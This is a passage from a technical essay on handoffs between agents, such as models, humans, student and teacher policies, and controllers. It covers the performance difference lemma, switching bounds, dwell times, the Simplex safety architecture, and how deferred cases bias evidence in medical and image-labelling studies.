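where λ converts dollars into probability of success. Suppose λ is 0.2 per dollar, the strong model succeeds 75% of the time for $0.70, and the cheap one needs another $0.20. The strong model scores 0.75 − 0.14 = 0.61, so the cheap one should continue if its chance of success is at least 65%. In their experiments they simplified this to a single threshold on the cheap model's estimated chance.

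If the cheap model falls short, the rule has the strong model restart from the original problem, with no option to continue the cheap model's work. Son and colleagues leave that option out because estimating how well it would go requires many expensive runs of the strong model, and because a model that reads another's reasoning tends to pick up its mistakes. Their choice assumes that Vᴮ(s) is rarely much below J(B). This sometimes holds. Ganz and colleagues found that for one pair of Claude models, restarting was both cheaper and more accurate than continuing from the full log.

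Often nobody can estimate the cost-to-go of a particular half-finished task, and the only information is how long such tasks usually take. Pal, Kostinski and Reuveni (2021), in *The inspection paradox in stochastic resetting*, give a criterion for that case. Interrupt a process at a random moment while it is running. If its total duration X varies from run to run, the average time still to go is

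E[X²] / (2 · E[X]).

Restarting occasionally at random moments shortens the process on average if the mean time remaining at such a moment exceeds the time a reset takes plus E[X], the mean length of a fresh run. For example, if a job takes 1 hour nine times out of ten and 21 hours otherwise, the mean is 3 hours. Long runs take up 70% of all running time, so a random interruption will usually land in one, and the mean time remaining is E[X²] / (2E[X]) = 45 / 6 = 7.5 hours. Restarting therefore helps if a reset takes less than 4.5 hours. If every job took exactly 3 hours, the mean time remaining would be 1.5 hours and restarting would waste work.

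The criterion assumes that a fresh run is a new draw from the same distribution. That is reasonable when long runs come from bad luck or an early wrong turn, but when runs are long because the task is hard, the next one will be long too. Pal and colleagues also consider resets that take longer the further the process has strayed, as is usual when someone has to undo another's work.

Some work can't be undone. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant asked to pay one outstanding invoice and send the receipt. The first model picks an invoice, the user confirms it, and the payment goes through before a second model takes over. If the second model starts again, it pays twice. If it takes the payment as proof that the job is done, the receipt never goes out. Even before the payment, the user's confirmation rules out choosing another invoice. Here K(s) is effectively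 infinite, and the second model has to finish the task from its current state.

One remedy is to list what is settled and what remains to be done before the successor proposes anything. The successor then submits a plan for all the remaining work, and it can't change anything until the plan passes a check against the list. Across five sets of tasks, GPT-5.4-mini handing over to GPT-5.5 in this way averaged 70.8% accuracy. GPT-5.5 working alone averaged 69.6% and cost about three times as much. So inheriting a half-finished task need not reduce accuracy, at least when the accepted work is sound. The method doesn't test whether the earlier choices were wise, and it can't recover a requirement that the list left out.

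### Before or after the harmful action

When neither recovery nor a restart is possible, a handoff to the human helps only if it happens before a slip. In the ten-step example, letting the machine take just the first step raises the total from 0.32 errors to 0.57. The machine's higher error rate on that step accounts for only 0.03 of the increase. The other 0.22 are errors the human makes later, because the machine is more likely to slip. Suppose each step of the human's time counts as 0.1 errors. A rule based only on the current step leaves the machine in charge, because the human would prevent only 0.03 errors on that step. A rule that also counts the later errors hands over immediately. After a slip, putting the human in charge adds 0.1 errors a step, on top of the 0.1 counted for the human's time.

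Joshi and colleagues' method compares deferring to an expert now with deferring one step later, and they built a simulation around this difference. It has eight states and lasts 15 steps. Each step earns a reward of 1, except in state 6, where it loses 5. The machine's policy causes harm in states 2, 3 and 4 by choosing actions that make state 6 more likely, although nothing has visibly gone wrong yet and the reward is still 1. With no penalty for deferring, the method handed over control in states 2, 3 and 4. A version that used only the immediate reward handed over in state 6, after the harm.

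The machine's policy alone scored −1.8 on average and the expert's policy 5.5 (higher is better). The full method beat both, scoring 8.0 while deferring about half the time. The short-sighted version did best when tuned to defer at every step, scoring 5.6, about the same as the expert.

Looking ahead depends on an accurate forecast. The simulation's rules change partway through, and a version of the method that assumed fixed rules also ended up deferring at every step. Looking ahead made almost no difference in a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where the effects of a dose show up quickly. The full method scored 36.9 and the short-sighted one 36.8, with similar amounts of deferral. On past records of HIV treatment, where drug resistance develops over years, the full method's estimated score in one case study was 14.8, compared with 9.7 for the short-sighted one. These estimates don't come from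 treating new patients, so they are weaker evidence than the simulations.

This assumes that someone can predict which actions cause harm. In the choice between Heaven and Hell, an agent with no prior knowledge can't tell the two actions apart, and trying one to find out may be a mistake it can't undo. Plaut and colleagues therefore have the agent ask a mentor before it acts whenever its state is unlike those it already knows about. They prove that the agent can come to perform nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often, provided that what it learns in one state applies to similar ones. Because the agent has to ask when all it knows is that the state is unfamiliar, many of its requests will turn out to have been unnecessary.

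## What can be guaranteed about a system that switches control?

Deciding on a handoff with the identity from the last section requires both agents' cost-to-go. When control changes hands many times, a related result, the performance difference lemma, is easier to use because it requires only one agent's cost-to-go. Kakade and Langford (2002) proved the lemma in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* while studying how a learning agent can change its policy without getting worse.

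### The performance difference lemma

Let Qᴮ(s, a) be the expected total cost of taking action a in state s and leaving B in charge from then on. If A chooses that action, the expected extra cost, compared with B acting at once, is

L(s) = Σₐ πᴬ(a | s) · Qᴮ(s, a) − Vᴮ(s).

L(s) is the price of letting A take one more step before B takes over. (With rewards in place of costs, the same quantity with its sign reversed is called the advantage.) The recoverability constant u is the most that a single action can contribute to it. The lemma is

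J(A) − J(B) = the sum over steps t of Σₛ dᴬₜ(s) · L(s).

*Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (Sun, 2021) gives a short proof. Like the proof of the uTε bound, it delays the handoff from A to B one step at a time and adds up the changes. Here, each change is the exact average of L(s) rather than an upper limit. In the ten-step example, the machine alone makes 0.70 more errors than the human alone, and 0.25 of that 0.70 comes from its first step.

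The sum is over the states A visits, but it uses B's cost-to-go. Kakade and Langford call a version of this the "measure mismatch". B's decisions may look almost impossible to improve in the states B usually visits, yet A may do far better overall because it reaches states where B would choose badly.

Many of the results below concern tasks with no fixed end, where costs are discounted: a cost t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. With γ = 0.99, a cost 100 steps ahead counts for 37% of its size, and a cost of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The lemma becomes

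J(A) − J(B) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σₛ dᴬ(s) · L(s),

where dᴬ(s) is now how often A visits s over the whole run, with later visits discounted in the same way.

Kakade and Langford used the lemma to analyse a simple switching rule in which A is normally in charge, but at each step B acts instead with probability α. Suppose that letting B take one step and then returning control to A lowers A's cost-to-go by 0.2 on average in the states A reaches, and never changes it by more than 1 in any state. With γ = 0.99, their theorem then guarantees a lower total cost only if B acts on fewer than about 0.11% of steps. The guarantee is limited because the average reduction was measured in the states A reaches, and the more often B acts, the less the run resembles A's. Kakade and Langford report that the bound is tight, so a better proof could not raise this limit for every task.

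### A student guarded by a teacher

A switching rule that depends on the state can do better than one that switches at random. In *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023) analysed a student (A) that learns to drive in a simulator while a fixed teacher (B) takes over in some states. Control returns to the student when the rule no longer calls for the teacher. The resulting mixed policy is M.

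Their first bound concerns the states that come up. The student practises on M's states but will later drive alone, so its practice is most useful if those states resemble its own. Measure the gap between two distributions by adding up the absolute differences, which gives 0 if they are identical and 2 if they have nothing in common. Then

gap between dᴹ and dᴬ ≤ γ/(1 − γ) · β · D.

D is the average gap between the teacher's and the student's action probabilities in the states M reaches. The weighted intervention rate, β, is the share of D that falls on steps where the teacher acts. On steps where the student acts, M matches the student, so those steps add nothing to the difference between them. The factor γ/(1 − γ) appears because one different action can change every later state.

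With γ = 0.99, that factor is 99. If the teacher acts on one step in 1,000 and always does something the student never would, βD is 0.002 and the gap is at most 0.2. If it acts on one step in 100, the bound is 1.98, which allows almost any difference. Xue and colleagues set their thresholds to keep the average intervention rate below 5%. At 5%, the bound rules out some differences only if the two agents' action probabilities differ by less than about 0.4 out of a possible 2 on the steps where the teacher acts.

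Two more bounds limit how far M's total cost can be from the teacher's, one for each of two switching rules. Under the action-based rule, the teacher takes over when the student is unlikely to do what the teacher would do. More precisely, it takes over when the log of the student's probability, averaged over the teacher's actions, falls below a threshold c. The bound is

|J(M) − J(B)| ≤ √2 · (1 − β) · C · √(H − c) / (1 − γ)².

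C is the largest possible cost of one step, and H is the average entropy of the teacher's policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. (The theorem in the main text has a misprint, with the teacher's own return in the middle of the inequality. The proof in the appendix has the mixed policy's return there.)

At γ = 0.99, dividing by (1 − γ)² means multiplying by 10,000. If the loss at each step is at most 1, the total discounted loss can't exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when the rest of the expression is below 0.01. One factor of 100 comes from the lemma and reflects the length of the task, and the other comes from assuming that any difference in action might make every later step go wrong.

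The value-based rule avoids that assumption. The teacher takes over only when the student's action would add more than ε to the teacher's cost-to-go, that is, when L(s) > ε. Applying the lemma to M and B gives the bound in three steps:

1. On steps where the teacher acts, M does what B would do, so the extra cost is zero.
2. On steps where the student acts, the extra cost is L(s), which the rule keeps at or below ε.
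3. If the student acts on a share p of steps (discounted as before), the average extra cost per step is at most pε, and so

J(M) ≤ J(B) + pε / (1 − γ).

The factor falls from 10,000 to 100. This comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because c is a log-probability, while ε is an amount of total cost that could itself be as large as 100. To limit the extra cost to 10, ε has to be about 0.1. The value-based rule has a clear advantage when the two agents often act differently but the difference seldom matters much.

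Xue and colleagues' version has 1 − β in place of p. Their proof takes the student's share of steps outside the average and replaces it with the weighted rate, which isn't valid in general. Suppose nine states in ten are easy, and in those the student makes an error costing 1 on 5% of steps, so L = 0.05. In the other tenth it would always make such an error. The teacher never errs, and nobody's action affects the next state. With ε = 0.05, the student acts in the easy states and the teacher in the rest, so the extra cost is 0.9 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, which equals the limit from the formula with p. But the teacher acts where the two disagree most, so β is 0.69, and the formula with 1 − β gives a limit of about 1.6, below the true cost. The appendix also states the theorem without either factor, and that version is correct, with a limit of 5 in this example.

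### Close to the teacher, in states the teacher knows

The value-based bound keeps the mixed policy close to the teacher working alone, but it doesn't guarantee that the mixed policy does at least as well as the student.

Xue and colleagues illustrate the two rules with a car stuck behind a slower one. The student wants to overtake, but the cautious teacher wants to follow. Under the action-based rule, the teacher takes over every time, so the car never gets past. Under the value-based rule, the student can overtake if that leads to a good enough return, and it did overtake in their simulator.

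But L(s) is calculated as if the teacher drives from the next step on. If a teacher brakes sharply whenever it is in the overtaking lane, pulling out has a high Qᴮ because the teacher would handle the rest badly. The rule therefore puts the teacher in charge before the student can start, and a student that could have overtaken safely by itself stays behind the slow car. The bound still holds because the mixed policy does as well as the teacher, even though the student would have done better alone.

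In other cases the same calculation picks the right agent. In the ten-step example, setting ε to zero puts the human in charge in F and the machine in U, which is the best arrangement found for that example.

The rule also needs values of Qᴮ in the states the student reaches, including some that the teacher would rarely reach. Xue and colleagues let the teacher drive for 50,000 steps, adding noise to its actions to widen the range of states, and trained ten networks to predict the teacher's returns. If the resulting estimate of L is wrong by up to e on the steps where the student acts, the limit on the lost return becomes p(ε + e)/(1 − γ), so an error of 0.5 can raise that limit by 50. Testing the networks on the teacher's own runs doesn't measure e, because those runs rarely reach some of the states where the student acts. For the same reason, B's test results don't measure how well it will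 perform after a handover.

As a precaution, the teacher also takes over when the networks' predictions vary too widely, which suggests that the state is unlike those in the training data. The teacher therefore takes control in states it may know little about. The bound still holds, because it compares M only with what the teacher would do from that state. Any harm is attributed to the earlier student action that led to the state, and the rule could have prevented that action only if the estimate had been accurate one step sooner.

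The guarantee was very loose. It allows a loss of nearly 120 units of return with the thresholds used in the experiments (ε = 1.2 and γ = 0.99), which is six times the bonus for reaching the destination. Actual performance was much better. Students trained under the value-based rule performed about equally well whether their teacher was good, mediocre or poor, and they outperformed the weaker teachers on roads they had not trained on. The weaker teachers held back students trained with an action-based rule. The action-based rule did best on one task, balancing a pendulum, where there is only one number to control and the teacher's action is usually close to the best one.

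The safety version of the bound also has a gap, because it combines reward and safety violations in one score, with a weight η on violations. The limit on violations therefore includes the mixed policy's gain in reward over the teacher, divided by η. A mixed policy that earns more reward by driving faster than the teacher may crash more often and still satisfy the bound.

### Extensions of the bounds

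In *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the fixed tolerance with a confidence level. Their car switches between a policy learned from human guidance and one that has kept learning from rewards. The second policy drives only when the estimated probability that its action leads to a higher return is above 1 − δ. In the bound, ε becomes √2 · σ · Φ⁻¹(δ), where σ is the largest standard deviation of the predicted returns and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. The factor 1/(1 − γ) and the faulty step with the weighted rate both remain.

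The formula also has a problem at strict confidence levels, where δ is below one half. Φ⁻¹(δ) is then negative, so the formula gives a guaranteed gain over the guided policy that grows with σ. But σ is only an upper limit on the spread, so a large σ can't guarantee a gain. If the predictions are right, it follows only that the mixed policy is no worse than the guided one. In simulation, 83% of test drives succeeded after the guided stage, and 91% after a further 950,000 steps of learning with the switch in place.

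A guarantee relative to both agents needs a different comparison. Xue, An and Yan, in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, use a separate program, the gate, to choose between a human and a learner. The gate compares the two options by the mixed policy's own cost-to-go, assuming that the gate will also make all later choices. It learns this from people, who judge whether each request for help was justified and whether the latest stretch of human control was better than the one before. In costs, the guarantee is

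J(M) ≤ the lower of J(human) and J(learner) + 2e / (1 − γ)²,

where e is the gate's largest error, in any state, about the cost of a single step. This rules out the overtaking problem, since a learner that does better alone sets the standard. The price is the return of the squared factor. At γ = 0.99 the error is multiplied by 20,000, so if the worst possible total is 100, e has to be below 0.005 everywhere. The proof also assumes that the gate has worked out the long-run consequences of its learned costs exactly.

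Xue, An and Yan also tested a method called RLIF, which used a value function learned from a fixed set of past runs to decide when to intervene. They scored the learner working alone after training, on a scale where 100 is about expert level. RLIF averaged 92 and 83 on two simulated walking robots but only 16 on a third, where their own method averaged 87. They attribute the failure to inaccurate values, which poor coverage would produce. The methods differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

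The most recent of these rules is the simplest. In Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, the student drives until its safety cost on one step exceeds a threshold, and the teacher then keeps control until the end of the run. The handoff follows the first sign of danger and doesn't rely on a forecast. The bound is again two-sided around the teacher's return, again with a factor of 1/(1 − γ)².

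Their driving task has five possible actions, and γ is 0.99. Even in the most favourable case, where the student gives every action the same probability, the bound rules out nothing until the teacher's weighted share of control exceeds about 99.4%. Huang and colleagues explicitly make no claim that performance will improve steadily or that the safety limits will hold. Their evidence for safety comes from experiments, in which the crash rate was 75% lower than that of a standard method that learns under a safety constraint.

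### Two stable controllers that fail together

A mixed policy can be unsafe even if each agent can be trusted to finish the task from any state. In control theory, a system is stable if it settles back to its target after a disturbance. *Stability of bimodal planar linear switched systems* (2021) notes that a system that switches between stable parts may still be unstable.

Lecture slides from TU Delft contain an example associated with the control theorist Michael Branicky. The state is a pair of numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the target is zero for both. Two controllers make them change at these rates:

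- Controller 1, with matrix [−1, 10; −100, −1]: x₁ changes at −x₁ + 10x₂, and x₂ at −100x₁ − x₂.
- Controller 2, with matrix [−1, 100; −10, −1]: x₁ changes at −x₁ + 100x₂, and x₂ at −10x₁ − x₂.

Both matrices have eigenvalues −1 ± 31.6i. The real part makes the state shrink towards zero like e⁻ᵗ, and the imaginary part makes it circle zero, taking about 0.05 units of time for each quarter turn. The path is a shrinking ellipse, which is √10 times as long in the x₂ direction as in the x₁ direction under controller 1, and the other way round under controller 2.

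If the state starts at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 under controller 1, a quarter turn takes it to the x₂ axis, at the far end of controller 1's ellipse, and multiplies its distance from the target by √10 × e^(−0.05), or about 3.0. If controller 1 keeps control, the next quarter turn brings the state back to the near end. If controller 2 takes over instead, the state is at the near end of controller 2's ellipse, and the next quarter turn takes it to the far end, multiplying the distance by 3.0 again.

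The switching rule in the example does this every time. It uses controller 1 when x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs and controller 2 when they have the same sign, so control changes hands at each axis. The table gives the distance from the target after each quarter turn under this rule and under the opposite rule.

| Quarter turns | Controller 1 alone | Controller 2 alone | Switching as in the example | Opposite rule |
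|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.01 | 0.30 | 3.01 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 9.05 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 2.72 | 0.27 | 27.2 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 82.0 | 0.008 |

Under the example's rule, the distance after five full turns, which take about one unit of time, is nearly four billion times what it was at the start. Under the opposite rule, the same two controllers reach the target much faster than either does alone. Neither controller's skill has changed, and either would bring the state back from any point if left in charge. *Instability in the Simplest Class of Continuous Switched Linear Systems* uses a similar rule to make another pair of stable systems unstable.

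Each controller has a measure of error, called a Lyapunov function, that always falls while that controller is in charge. For controller 2, it is x₁² + 10x₂². If a single measure falls under both controllers, any pattern of switching is safe, but no such measure exists here. Controller 1 raises controller 2's measure in almost all of the region where the rule puts controller 1 in charge.

Vᴮ has a similar role in the value-based rule. A teacher that took over whenever the student was about to raise the teacher's cost-to-go would stop this kind of growth, because it would judge every step by the same measure. *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Branicky, 1993) introduced the method of multiple Lyapunov functions, which gives each agent its own measure when no single one works for both. In its usual form, the method requires that whenever an agent takes over, its measure is no higher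 than when it last took over.

### Minimum time in control

A simpler remedy is to make each agent keep control for a minimum period, called a dwell time. In the example, a stint of length τ multiplies the distance from the target by at most √10 · e^(−τ), which is below 1 when τ exceeds ½ ln 10, or about 1.15. The rule that made the system unstable switched after 0.05 units, about 1/23 of that threshold. With stints of at least 2 units, the distance falls by more than half between switches, whatever the state when control changes hands.

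More generally, if an agent left in charge can at first increase the error by a factor of up to c but then reduces it at rate λ, a dwell time longer than ln(c)/λ is enough. A weaker condition on the average time between switches also works, which allows a few quick switches if long stints offset them. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since the opposite rule in the table also switches every 0.05 units and works very well.

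Dwell times can reduce performance when the agent in charge performs poorly. In their main experiments, Xue, An and Yan had the simulated human keep control for four steps at a time. When they extended this to ten, the learner's average scores on the three robots fell from 94 to 31, 118 to 64, and 87 to 80. They suggest that longer stints moved the training data further from the learner's own states and that imperfect human control sometimes ended runs early. Two steps did about as well as four on two of the robots and worse on the third.

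The argument for dwell times also depends on each agent being able to recover from any state it inherits, given enough time. Linear controllers meet this condition, but a driver who takes over two metres from a wall cannot recover, however long their turn in control is.

### Handing over while the backup can still recover

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, is designed for that situation. It combines a complex controller, which performs well but which nobody can fully verify, with a simple backup that engineers can analyse. Before the system runs, the engineers work out the backup's recovery region, the set of states from which it can keep the system within its safety limits. A monitor then checks the state at regular intervals. The complex controller stays in charge only if every state it could reach before the next check is inside the region.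 Otherwise the backup takes over at once.

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second, and its backup can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared. The car needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop, but the backup has to take over before the gap is that small because the car may speed up between checks. If the monitor checks every half second and the complex controller might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared in between, the car could cover 10.25 metres and reach 21 metres per second, from which it needs 44.1 metres to stop. The backup therefore has to take over unless the gap is at least 54.4 metres. If the monitor left the complex controller in charge at 50 metres, the car could be less than 40 metres from the obstacle at the next check and need 44.1 metres to stop.

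The proof takes one check at a time. If the state is inside the backup's region now, either the complex controller continues, because the monitor has calculated that the next state will also be inside, or the backup takes over from a state it can handle. The backup therefore never inherits a state outside its region, however bad the complex controller is.

If the lemma is applied with a penalty of 1 for a crash and 0 for everything else, Vᴮ is zero throughout the recovery region, and no action the monitor permits can raise it. This is the value-based rule with ε = 0 and a calculated Vᴮ instead of an estimated one. Since pε/(1 − γ) is zero, the guarantee doesn't weaken as the task gets longer.

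Repeated switching can't cause a crash either, because every switch happens inside the region, but it can make the ride unpleasant. Designers therefore often wait until there is some margin before returning control to the complex controller. The guarantee doesn't cover progress, so a car that stops well short of every obstacle and never arrives still satisfies it.

The calculation has to include any delay in taking over. If the backup is a person who needs three seconds to take over after the monitor's signal, the car might accelerate for 3.5 seconds, including the half second between checks, and the required gap grows from 54 metres to about 155. The calculation also requires knowing how the car responds and how hard it can brake. On ice, where the car might brake at only 1 metre per second squared, stopping from 20 metres per second takes 200 metres, so the region calculated for a dry road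 is wrong.

A car's equations of motion make this calculation possible, but no equations nearly as reliable exist for a hospital patient or a half-finished code repair. In those cases the recovery region has to be estimated from data, as when Fatemi and colleagues estimated which patients were in dead-ends, so it is subject to the same errors as an estimated Qᴮ.

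## Why do successors receive the hardest states, and how does this distort the evidence?

In the Simplex architecture, the backup takes over only when the car is almost past the point where the backup could stop it, so a log of the backup's work would contain little except near-emergencies. Many successors are in a similar position because people and machines tend to hand over control when something is going wrong. The states they receive can be harder than average for three reasons, and handing over earlier addresses only two of them.

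The handover trigger may select cases that are hard for anyone. A program that passes on the X-rays it classifies with low confidence will pass on the blurred ones, which a radiologist also finds difficult. Handing these over sooner would not make them easier to read. A looser trigger would raise the radiologist's average accuracy, but only by adding easier images.

**Inherited damage.** The predecessor's own errors may have made the state hard. In the ten-step example, the human errs far more often in the unfamiliar region. The task spends about eight times as long there when the machine starts as when the human does everything, so an early enough handoff would avoid most of that time.

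A late alarm may leave the successor too little time to act. A driver who can brake safely 55 metres from an obstacle may be unable to avoid hitting it from 35 metres in the same car. An earlier handoff gives the successor that time, but it also means taking over in many runs that would have gone well anyway.

A simulator can separate these causes. If the successor does just as badly when it starts the same task from the beginning, the task is hard. If it does well from the beginning but badly from the saved state even with unlimited time, the predecessor caused the problem. If extra time lets it recover from that state, the alarm came too late.

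Hospital records rarely allow such a test. According to The Hospitalist, patients moved unexpectedly from a ward to intensive care die more often than those who go there directly from the emergency department. Some small studies suggest that recognizing the danger earlier might help, but an illness that staff are slow to recognize may also be harder to treat.

### Forecasting from the wrong average

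Suppose a machine handles 90% of cases itself, with an error rate of 2%, and sends the rest to a person. The machine would have erred on 15% of the cases it sends, and the person errs on 20% of them. Sending them to the person therefore raises the overall error rate from 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 15% = 3.3% to 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. The obvious forecast would instead use the person's average error rate across all cases. If that average is 5%, the forecast is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 5% = 2.3%, almost a third lower than the machine's error rate alone.

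| | Share of cases | Machine's error rate | Person's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases the machine keeps | 90% | 2% | 3.3% |
| Cases the machine sends on | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| All cases | 100% | 3.3% | 5% |

The person's 3.3% on the first row follows from the other two figures in that column. What the system needs to estimate is

change in total error = share sent on × (person's error rate on those cases − machine's error rate on the same cases).

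Here that is 0.1 × (20% − 15%) = 0.5 percentage points. This formula is the handoff identity for a single-step task, and it doesn't include the person's overall average.

If the program's answers to the cases it passed on are available, its accuracy on those cases can be subtracted from that of the people who took them over. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024) did this for several datasets in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*. When the program kept 90% of cases, people were 29.5 points more accurate than the program on the possible hate speech it passed on, and 26.5 points more accurate on small photographs. On galaxy images, people did worse than the program when it passed on more than about 30% of cases, and showed no clear gain when it passed on fewer. Averages can also hide differences between groups. On chest X-rays, deferral clearly improved accuracy for male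 patients but not for female patients.

Sometimes nobody has the machine's answers, perhaps because the owner won't release them to an auditor. Palomba and colleagues then compare cases on either side of the threshold for handing over. If the machine sends on every case with a score above the threshold, cases just above and just below it should be almost equally hard, so a sudden change in accuracy there measures the effect of giving the case to a person. This works only if each agent's accuracy would otherwise change smoothly at the threshold. The estimate also applies only near the threshold, so it can't show how the machine would have done on the cases with the highest scores.

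Even a correct average for the deferred cases may not be enough to find the best rule for deferring. In the example, the 10% of cases might consist of two equal groups, with the machine erring 25% of the time and the person 10% in the first, and the machine 5% and the person 30% in the second. The averages are still 15% for the machine and 20% for the person, but sending only the first group to the person lowers the total error to 2.55%, compared with 3.3% when the machine handles every case.

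Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, prove that the best rule for a given machine has this general form. The rule subtracts the person's expected error from the machine's on each case and defers to the person when the difference exceeds a threshold. The threshold is zero if the person's time is unlimited, and otherwise high enough to keep within the limit. A rule based only on the machine's uncertainty ignores the person's expected error. Neither error is known when a new case arrives, so Okati and colleagues train another model to approximate the best rule.

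### How people do on the cases they receive

Automatic cameras in the Serengeti photograph anything that seems to move, and most of the pictures contain no animal. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) used a model that sorted these pictures and deferred to humans on about 1% of them. The model was right on 97.8% of the pictures it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred. Individual volunteers were right about 96% of the time on ordinary pictures, but 198 people recruited online were right on only 58.4% of the deferred pictures without any information from the model.

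The last two figures come from different people, so experience may explain part of the gap. The experimenters also chose the deferred pictures so that the model was right on exactly half. But people clearly did worse on the pictures the model got wrong. They were right on 50.5% of those, which is no better than chance, and on 66.3% of the pictures the model got right. Weighting these figures by the model's real success rate on deferred pictures gives people an accuracy of about 59.6%, roughly 2 points better than the model's. A forecast based on the volunteers' average would have predicted a gain of 38 points. Inherited damage can't explain this result, because a photograph doesn't get worse when a model examines it.

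Some of the apparent difficulty can come from errors in the answer key. In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024), people with legal training checked statements against confidentiality agreements, but received only statements that a model had apparently got wrong. Their F1 score, which balances false positives against missed answers, was 34.2%, although similar people had done well alone in a very small earlier check. When a researcher reviewed 29 of the answers and corrected the key in 11 cases, the score on those 29 rose from 34.9% to 79.4%. The new figure is probably too high, because the researcher changed the key only after agreeing with the participant's reasoning.

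Still, selecting a model's apparent errors also selects for mistakes in the answer key. Imagine 1,000 statements, 30 of them with a wrong answer in the key, and a model that is actually right 90% of the time. It answers about 27 of the 30 correctly, and the key marks those answers wrong. It also makes about 97 real errors on the other 970. The faulty entries are 3% of the key but account for more than a fifth of the model's apparent errors.

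Many studies use people's past decisions on the same cases instead of running new experiments. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a system that decides the cases it is confident about and refers the rest to a radiologist. On data from two new screening sites, the system found 2.6 percentage points more of the cancers than a radiologist alone and correctly cleared 1.0 point more of the healthy women. The simulation used radiologists' real decisions on the referred scans, so it avoids the error of using their average accuracy across all scans. But it assumes they would have made the same decisions if they had received only the referred scans.

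That assumption can fail if the mix of cases changes. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compares decisions on the same 758 mammograms in two settings. In routine screening, where cancer is rare, radiologists found 61% of the cancers and correctly cleared 98% of the healthy women. In a study where half the scans showed cancer, the figures were 81% and 67%. Other differences between the two settings may have contributed to the gap. The problem may be smaller for Leibig and colleagues, who report that cancer was about as common among the referred scans as in the whole population.

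### Telling people that a case was deferred

The message that comes with a case can also change the decision. When Bondi and colleagues told participants that the model had deferred, without giving its prediction, accuracy rose from 58.4% to 61.9%. That 3.5-point rise is larger than people's estimated 2-point advantage over the model on these pictures. The researchers suspect that participants expected a hard picture and concentrated more, but they didn't measure how long people spent on each one.

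Showing people the model's prediction made them less accurate. When they saw the prediction alone, their accuracy rose by 5.1 points on pictures the model had got right but fell by 8.7 points on those it had got wrong. People already tended to agree with the model when it was right, so there were fewer answers for a correct prediction to improve.

A later experiment with clinicians found that announcing a deferral had a harmful effect. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments based on descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination of them. In one group, the system replaced its wrong predictions and a few correct ones with the message "the model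 defers to you". The table compares decisions on the conditions where the system had a potentially harmful prediction.

| | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI shows its predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions stopped the overtreatment, but clinicians missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the predictions. The fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. Because the comparison concerns the same set of conditions, harder cases don't explain it. (The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness might have contributed.)

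Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed beforehand that they understood it didn't mean this. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn their attention to the other conditions. That could explain the difference from the Serengeti study, where each picture involved only one question, which the model either answered or left unanswered. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by only 2 among those who had, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians. The error rate for deferred cases therefore has to be measured with people who receive them as they would in practice, with the same message on the screen.

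### Blaming whoever receives the hard cases

The reverse mistake is to judge a successor by its raw results. In the earlier example, a more skilled person might err on 10% of the cases the machine hands over, while the machine errs on 2% of those it keeps. A simple comparison makes the person look five times worse. But the machine would have erred on 15% of the cases it hands over, so the person prevents a third of those errors. A manager who relied on the raw figures might replace the person with the machine, and those errors would return.

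Hospitals that accept transfers face this problem. Relias Media's *The Downside of Accepting Critically Ill Patients in Transfer* summarizes a study by Rosenberg and colleagues of an intensive care unit at the University of Michigan. Patients transferred from other hospitals were sicker and had worse outcomes than those admitted directly, so benchmarks that ignored where patients came from wrongly indicated that the unit had too many deaths.

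Adjusting for how ill patients are may not be enough. *Does ICU Benchmarking Really Work* describes a study by Combes and colleagues of 3,416 patients in a French intensive care unit, about 1,000 of whom came from other hospitals' wards or from other intensive care units. The transferred patients died more often, and neither the severity of their illness nor the mix of diagnoses explained the difference. The cause could be earlier treatment, lost time, or something about the receiving unit that affects transferred patients in particular. *Demographics and outcomes of critically ill patients transferred from other hospitals* cites several studies that found worse outcomes after transfer, but also a study of rural patients and a meta-analysis of trauma patients that found no difference in deaths.

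Researchers can evaluate the receiving unit by comparing patients who arrive in the same condition, but to evaluate the decision to transfer them, they must estimate how the same patients would have done if they had stayed.

### Comparing the same tasks

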